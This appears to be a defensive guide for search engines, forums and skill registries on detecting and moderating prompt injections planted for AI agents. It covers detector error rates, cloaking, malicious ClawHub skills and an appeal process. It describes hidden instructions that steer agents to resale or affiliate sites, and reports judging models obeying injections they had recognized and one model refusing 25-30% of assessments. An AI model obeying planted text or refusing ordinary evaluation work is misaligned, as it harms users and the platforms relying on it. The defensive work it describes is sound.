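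A judging model also reads the planted text, so the text could manipulate it too. Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes followed an injection during a task even though they had recognized it when asked to look for one. A platform should therefore give the judging model no tools and accept only a fixed set of answers from it. The platform also needs a policy for refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to assess between 25% and 30% of the test pages, and counting each refusal as a flag raised its false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

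### Human review

Human reviewers can investigate what a text alone doesn't reveal, such as whether a conference authorized a trap or whether a recommended restaurant exists. Their time is the most expensive part of the pipeline, so it helps to judge repeated text in batches, as Khodayari and colleagues did. They also sorted matches by location. A phrase in a block marked as a code example was often part of a tutorial, and they reviewed text in tiny type or set not to display first.

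In Shire and Kim's study, two reviewers disagreed only once in 200 cases about whether a prompt was harmless, but they agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a prompt was security-related. A moderator's form should therefore put narrow questions, such as whether visitors can see the text and what request it contains, before the question of whether it breaks the rule.

### Why most flags can be wrong

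A detector that found 99% of injected pages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent ones would be better than any in the table. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 affected pages among the 1.2 billion they surveyed. On those 1.2 billion pages, the detector would correctly flag about 9,600 and wrongly flag about 1.2 million, so only 0.8% of the flagged pages would be injected. Checking the false flags at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

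In general, if a share *b* of pages is affected, and the detector finds a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Half the flags are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal. With the survey's *b* of about eight per million, *f* must be about the same, or 0.0008%. The survey's figure is a lower bound, but even if injected pages were ten times as common, precision would rise only to about 7%.

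The survey's own keyword search did far better, and the researchers confirmed 43% of its matches. The search wrongly flagged roughly 10,700 pages, about nine per million. That number is low because it looked only for explicit phrases. Nobody knows what share of all injections it found, because the estimate of how many exist comes from the same search.

A broader filter flags more pages that then need checking. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a browser agent's classifier or phrase patterns had flagged as suspicious. They had three large models judge each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four out of six votes needed to count as an injection.

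Doing the keyword search first also greatly reduces the cost. The search found at least one match on 20,350 pages. Running the most expensive model in Chen and colleagues' comparison on those pages would cost less than $4,000, compared with $217 million for the whole collection.

The calculation improves where attacks are more common. The table assumes a detector that finds 99% of them:

| How common the attacks are | Precision if it wrongly flags 0.1% | Precision if it wrongly flags 1% |
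|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million (web pages) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a possible rate for a registry) | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (hidden text in résumés) | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 (a possible rate among reported pages) | 99% | 92% |

A registry also handles far fewer items than a search engine, so it can run slow checks on every release. But a detector built for web pages would probably flag many harmless skills. A page is more likely to be manipulative if a user or an AI developer has reported it, because somebody has already noticed a problem. Some reports will be mistaken, and a company may report a competitor out of spite, but the platform can examine a single page thoroughly.

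### Cloaking, images, other languages and ordinary prose

Every check described so far depends on the copy of the page that the platform receives. A site that uses cloaking can send the platform a clean copy and send AI agents one with the planted instruction. Murray notes that researchers have looked for cloaking by comparing the page a crawler receives with the one a visitor's browser shows. A platform could request each suspicious page once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of an AI crawler, using network addresses that nobody associates with the platform, and compare the two copies.

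Someone would have to interpret the differences, because advertisements and prices change between visits and some sites openly offer AI systems a Markdown copy. The test also fails if the site checks network addresses. Anyone can copy a crawler's name but not its address, so the site can recognize an impostor and send it the clean page. AI developers know what their own agents received, and their reports may be the only way to catch such a site.

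Phrase matching can't find words inside an image until OCR has extracted them. Detectors that examine screenshots directly vary widely in accuracy. Chen and colleagues' version had an F1 score of 93% and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages, but GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78% on its best text format to 38% on screenshots. Some image attacks contain no readable words. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which slight changes to an image's pixels steered an agent, and their detector doesn't cover images. Platforms can transcribe speech and check the transcript, but none of these evaluations tested recordings, so their error rates can't be applied to audio.

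Most detectors work best in English. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that the detection rate in the first BrowseSafe test fell to 76% for multilingual attacks, because many models relied too heavily on English trigger words. A language mismatch between an injection and its page can also be a clue. In 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the two shared no language, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not. Many legitimate pages also mix languages, so a mismatch is only a reason to check further.

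Visible persuasion is the hardest to detect because it leaves no technical trace. The comment recommending Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant, contained no hidden characters or commands. Search Engine Journal reports that the researchers who planted it tried leaving out pages written by the public, screening those pages with a language model, and checking the finished report for unsupported claims. Each defence either failed to stop the attack or made the answers worse. A better text detector is unlikely to solve this, so investigators have to rely on accounts, payments and posting patterns. Google has not said how it will enforce its ban on manipulating AI answers, though it handles most spam with an automatic system called SpamBrain and manual reviews.

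### Auditing a detector before it triggers sanctions

A platform should first run the detector on its own content without penalizing anyone. Liu found that false positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict false positive rates on the records that agents read. Removing the markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate on it from 25% to 6%. A forum that will screen plain-text comments should therefore test plain-text comments, and ask the vendor whether the detector was trained on data from the benchmark used to advertise it.

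A detector's overall score is a poor basis for deciding whether to use it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector with acceptable scores can still block too many legitimate texts to be usable. The platform should choose a threshold on one sample and measure the errors on another, because using the same sample for both makes the detector look more accurate than it is.

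A very low false positive rate is hard to verify directly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below eight per million, auditors would need to run the detector on about 375,000 innocent pages and get no false alarms. Precision is easier to measure, because reviewers can judge a random sample of flagged items without seeing the detector's scores. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

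Auditors need a different test for missed attacks, since a random sample of unflagged web pages would almost never contain one. They can insert known attacks into private copies of ordinary pages, vary the attacks' wording and language, and count how many the detector finds.

A detector's results should be broken down by language and type of content, with separate figures for security tutorials, screen-reader text, opt-out notices and authorized traps. Even if 95% of its flags are correct overall, most of its flags on Persian pages could still be wrong. Shire and Kim also recommend reporting errors on harmless, security-related text alongside the overall score.

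The platform should set the precision it requires before it sees the results, and set it higher for suspending an account than for sending a page to a reviewer. It also has to repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the detector, because a threshold that was safe for one version may be useless for the next. Shire and Kim trained the same model five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

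## Choosing a response: cleaning, labelling, demotion, removal and appeal

Even a good detector makes mistakes, so a platform should weigh the harm a text could do against the damage a wrong decision would cause. Taking down a text by mistake can close a business's website, while a mistaken label does an author little harm.

### From the mildest response to the most severe

Cleaning is the mildest response. A search engine can leave hidden text out of the copy it supplies to AI assistants. The filter has to let opt-out notices and screen-reader text through, and it doesn't protect an agent that opens the original page. The search engine should store the uncleaned version so that someone can check what the filter removed and restore anything it removed by mistake.

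A platform can instead show people that a file contains hidden text. Since May 2025, GitHub has displayed a warning on files with hidden Unicode characters. GitHub (2025) explains that these characters can make code appear one way and mean something else, especially to AI. GitHub doesn't block the file, but advises readers to open it in an editor that reveals the characters and to check that they are necessary. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a similar notice for characters that change the direction of text, and said that people who use them intentionally could ignore it.

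These warnings cover only the tricks they were built for. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, told a reader on daniel.haxx.se (2025) that GitHub's new warning didn't help with the problem that worried him, letters that look like ordinary ones but are different characters. Harmless text can also set off the warnings. In *Invisible Unicode warning for footnote in README*, osep_redmine (2023) traced a warning of "unexpected and malicious results" on the code host Bitbucket to an ordinary non-breaking space after a footnote. GitHub displays its warning on its website, so an agent that downloads the files may never receive it.

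Agents need labels they can read. A search engine could return one with each result, in a field that the page's author can't edit. A label inside the page would be useless, because a spammer could write a fake one declaring the page safe.

Demotion suits text meant to win recommendations, because it reduces the visibility the author wanted but leaves the page open to anyone with the address. Quarantine is for text that could do serious harm before a reviewer can examine it. The platform hides the item or delays its release, and should set a deadline for the review so that the item doesn't stay hidden indefinitely without a decision to remove it. Removal is appropriate once a person has confirmed that a text contains instructions for agents to steal, destroy or make unauthorized payments. Suspending an account also removes the author's innocent work, so it should normally require repeated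 abuse or clear evidence that the account exists to cause harm.

A platform can also share indicators with other services, such as the text, its location and the address it sends data to. Unit 42 shared its findings about malicious agent skills with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies use them to protect their customers. Sharing also spreads errors, because another company may block an author without reviewing the case. A useful report therefore includes the evidence and whether a person reviewed it.

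| Platform | Usual response | Response to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Sanitize its own copy; label or demote deceptive pages | Drop the page from results |
| Forum | Strip hidden formatting from every post | Delete the comment; suspend accounts that keep posting such text |
| Web host | Send the owner the evidence and ask for a correction | Block the single page if possible, otherwise the site |
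| Document server | Ask the author for a clean version | Hold a new submission; withdraw a published one and leave a notice in its place |
| Software registry | Show the raw file and scan results | Block the version, warn people who installed it, suspend the publisher |

A host that can only switch off a whole site should act less readily than the others. If it took a council's site offline over one hidden line about bin charges, residents would also lose the pages on schools and housing. Mastodon is a network of independently run social media servers, and its *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* allows it to cut off a whole server when the server itself is the source of the problem, for instance because it shows a pattern of harmful behaviour. A host could apply the same test and take down a site built for fraud, but contact the owner of an otherwise honest one.

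### Telling owners about text they did not write

A scan can't show whether the owner or an intruder added a line. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a malware campaign in which the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add malicious files to 20 genuine developers' repositories. Suspending those developers would have punished victims.

Search engines and browsers have dealt with hacked sites for years. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps a list of dangerous pages, and several browsers show a full-page warning before opening one. Google also notifies site owners registered with its Search Console, gives them examples of affected pages, and lets them request a review after cleaning the site.

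Frank Li and colleagues measured the effect of such notices in *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), which covered 760,935 incidents that Google detected over a year. Contacting owners directly raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. Some of that difference may arise because owners who register for Google's messages probably look after their sites better. About 80% of owners who asked for a review had removed the visible signs of the attack by their first request. But attackers compromised more than 12% of the sites again within 30 days, often because the owner had not fixed the original weakness.

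Owners can't find hidden instructions just by opening the page, so the notice should quote the text, give its location in the code, and suggest checking plugins, templates and passwords.

### What ClawHub scanned, blocked and missed

ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has tried several of these responses since an attack in early 2026. The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, which were part of a campaign it called ClawHavoc. By 16 February, Koi (2026) had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 in total. Many posed as useful tools and installed software that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

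*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites another security team that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. (Totals depend on how researchers count copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name or account.) Banning accounts was efficient because so few publishers were responsible, but it was easy to get around, since a new publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

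ClawHub then began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines and uses AI to review what a skill does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub approved skills rated benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. In June it announced the addition of SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. OpenClaw shows SkillSpector's findings as advisories, which do not block a skill by themselves.

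*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of OpenClaw and NVIDIA, reports results for 67,453 skills. ClawHub's automated reviewer rated 41,743 clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. Blocking the suspicious skills as well as the malicious ones would have removed more than a third of the registry. One of the suspicious skills, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was a genuine remote control for Roku television devices that did not properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. A warning was a sensible response to that skill, though users may stop reading warnings that appear on so many listings.

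The scans also missed attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three of them that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. Its detector flagged 620 skills in all, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Automatic removal would have deleted the other 220, which the reviewers had not confirmed.

Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. One had 22 megabytes of filler after its harmful command, which made the file too large for many scanners. Another, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser and told agents to recommend products through the publisher's affiliate links. It fetched the product list from an outside site, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts once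 Unit 42 reported them. But another security company had publicly reported the oversized skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May. A registry therefore needs somebody to follow outside reports as well as scan results.

The ClawHub registry's three scanners passed many skills that human reviewers would have examined. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills, at first separately and without seeing the scan results. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the other two caught 22% and 25%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang recommend using signs of risk to decide what people review first, rather than as an automatic blocklist.

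ClawHub's rule-based scanner looks more suitable for automatic blocking. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rebuilt it and ran it on 1,477 skills. It blocked none of the 591 harmless ones, but caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. With a sample of 591, the true error rate for harmless skills could still be about 0.5%. In a registry of ClawHub's size, that could mean over 300 wrongly blocked skills, so publishers would still need a way to appeal.

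### A package that writes promotional prompts

Some software makes manipulation easy but isn't malware, such as CiteMET, the npm package that Microsoft connected with promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons. A copy of its documentation on PkgStats includes a template for telling the assistant to remember a brand as the authoritative source on a subject. *AI Share Button URL Creator*, a page promoting the method, describes the buttons as sharing tools that build a brand's "presence in AI memory".

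npm does not appear to have announced whether it will keep the package. The case for removal is that the documentation invites site owners to plant instructions their visitors haven't agreed to. On the other hand, a site owner can use the same code to make an honest button that asks only for a summary, and anyone could rewrite the code in a few minutes.

npm could first ask the maintainer to take the memory instruction out of the templates, and warn people who install the package in the meantime. If the maintainer refused, removal would be easier to justify. It would have only a small effect on the practice, though, since buttons already on websites may keep working. AI developers can do more by making assistants ask before they save anything from a prompt that arrived through a link.

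### One disputed page, from flag to appeal

Suppose a search engine's scan flags a small museum's website. White text on a white background tells AI assistants that the lift is out of order and that they should send ticket buyers to a particular resale site. The museum wrote the line about the lift. It has never seen the one about tickets, which came with a booking plugin. The search engine could handle the case as follows:

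1. **Keep the evidence.** It saves the raw page, the response headers, a screenshot, the time, and the name and network address its crawler used. It does this before contacting anyone, because the text may disappear afterwards.
2. **Have a person check the flag.** The reviewer confirms that visitors can't see either line and, wrongly, treats both as manipulation.
3. **Limit the harm.** The search engine removes both lines from the copy it gives AI systems but leaves the museum's ranking alone. If the text had told agents to make a payment, it would have hidden the page immediately.
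4. **Give the reason.** The notice quotes both lines, says where they are, names the rule and explains how to appeal. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* offers a comparable service, letting publishers download the scan results for a version that ClawHub has blocked.
5. **Allow time to fix the page.** Two weeks would be reasonable for a small organization. The museum deletes the ticket line, removes the plugin, and appeals over the lift.
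6. **Give the appeal to someone else.** A second reviewer looks at the saved page without seeing the detector's score. The lift note is true and harms nobody, so the reviewer allows it.
7. **Restore what was lost.** The search engine puts the lift note back in its machine copy, removes any label, and corrects the report it sent to other services.

The museum's reply makes two different claims, that it has fixed one line and that the search engine was wrong about the other. In one version of its rules, OpenClaw similarly asks publishers to explain what they changed or why a flag is incorrect. That version also lets them request a new scan, but the same scanner may repeat its mistake, so a new scan can't replace a human review.

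Account bans need particular care because they affect all of a publisher's work. ClawHub checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and can automatically send a warning with a deadline. If a publisher still exceeds the abuse threshold at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may ban the account automatically, though it excludes less certain signals from this process. A person should confirm such a ban before it takes effect, unless the account is actively spreading malware.

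### Figures to publish and signs of failure

A platform should publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its actions help:

- The number of items it sanitized, labelled, demoted, quarantined and removed, and the number of accounts it suspended.
- The share of appeals it upheld because the original decision was wrong, counted separately from cases it closed because the owner fixed the page.
- The typical time from publication to action, and from a successful appeal to restoration.
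- The error rate in a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, since many authors won't know how to appeal or won't bother.
- An estimate of the harmful actions it prevented.

The number of harmful actions prevented is the hardest figure to produce. A platform can run the planted text against several current agents in a sandbox and multiply the share that obey by the number of agent visits the page would have had. If a page receives 5,000 such visits a month and agents obey in two of every 1,000 tests, removing it prevents about ten harmful actions a month. The platform should give a range and state its assumptions, because the agents that visit may differ from the ones it tested. Counting every flagged item as a prevented attack would be badly misleading, since on ClawHub's figures it would add 25,504 suspicious skills to 206 malicious ones.

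Authors may also change tactics in response to a rule. If hidden commands become rarer while imitation reviews and self-made rankings increase, the rule has moved the manipulation into visible text. A platform can look for this by regularly asking AI assistants the same shopping questions and checking which sources they cite. On ClawHub, OpenSourceMalware found 37 skills from one account in a campaign that kept its malicious files on outside websites, beyond the registry's scans. Scanning didn't necessarily cause this, since Unit 42 reports that attackers were already using outside sites in the first wave.

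Copies can also stay online after the original is removed. In the campaign that used the stolen GitHub token, the attacker's original account was gone by late November, but 487 public repositories still carried the malware, and 413 of them were forks (users' copies of a project). When a registry removes something, it should search for identical files and notify their owners.

A rise in upheld appeals can mean that a detector has got worse or that more people have found the appeal form, so the platform should compare upheld appeals with the error rate in the random sample. Reports from competitors also need checking. Under one published version of its rules, ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it, so someone with four accounts could hide a rival's skill until a moderator looked at it. ClawHub can penalize people who abuse reporting, but by then the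 rival may have lost customers. It is safer to use reports to decide which items a moderator checks first, and to give less weight to reporters who are often wrong.
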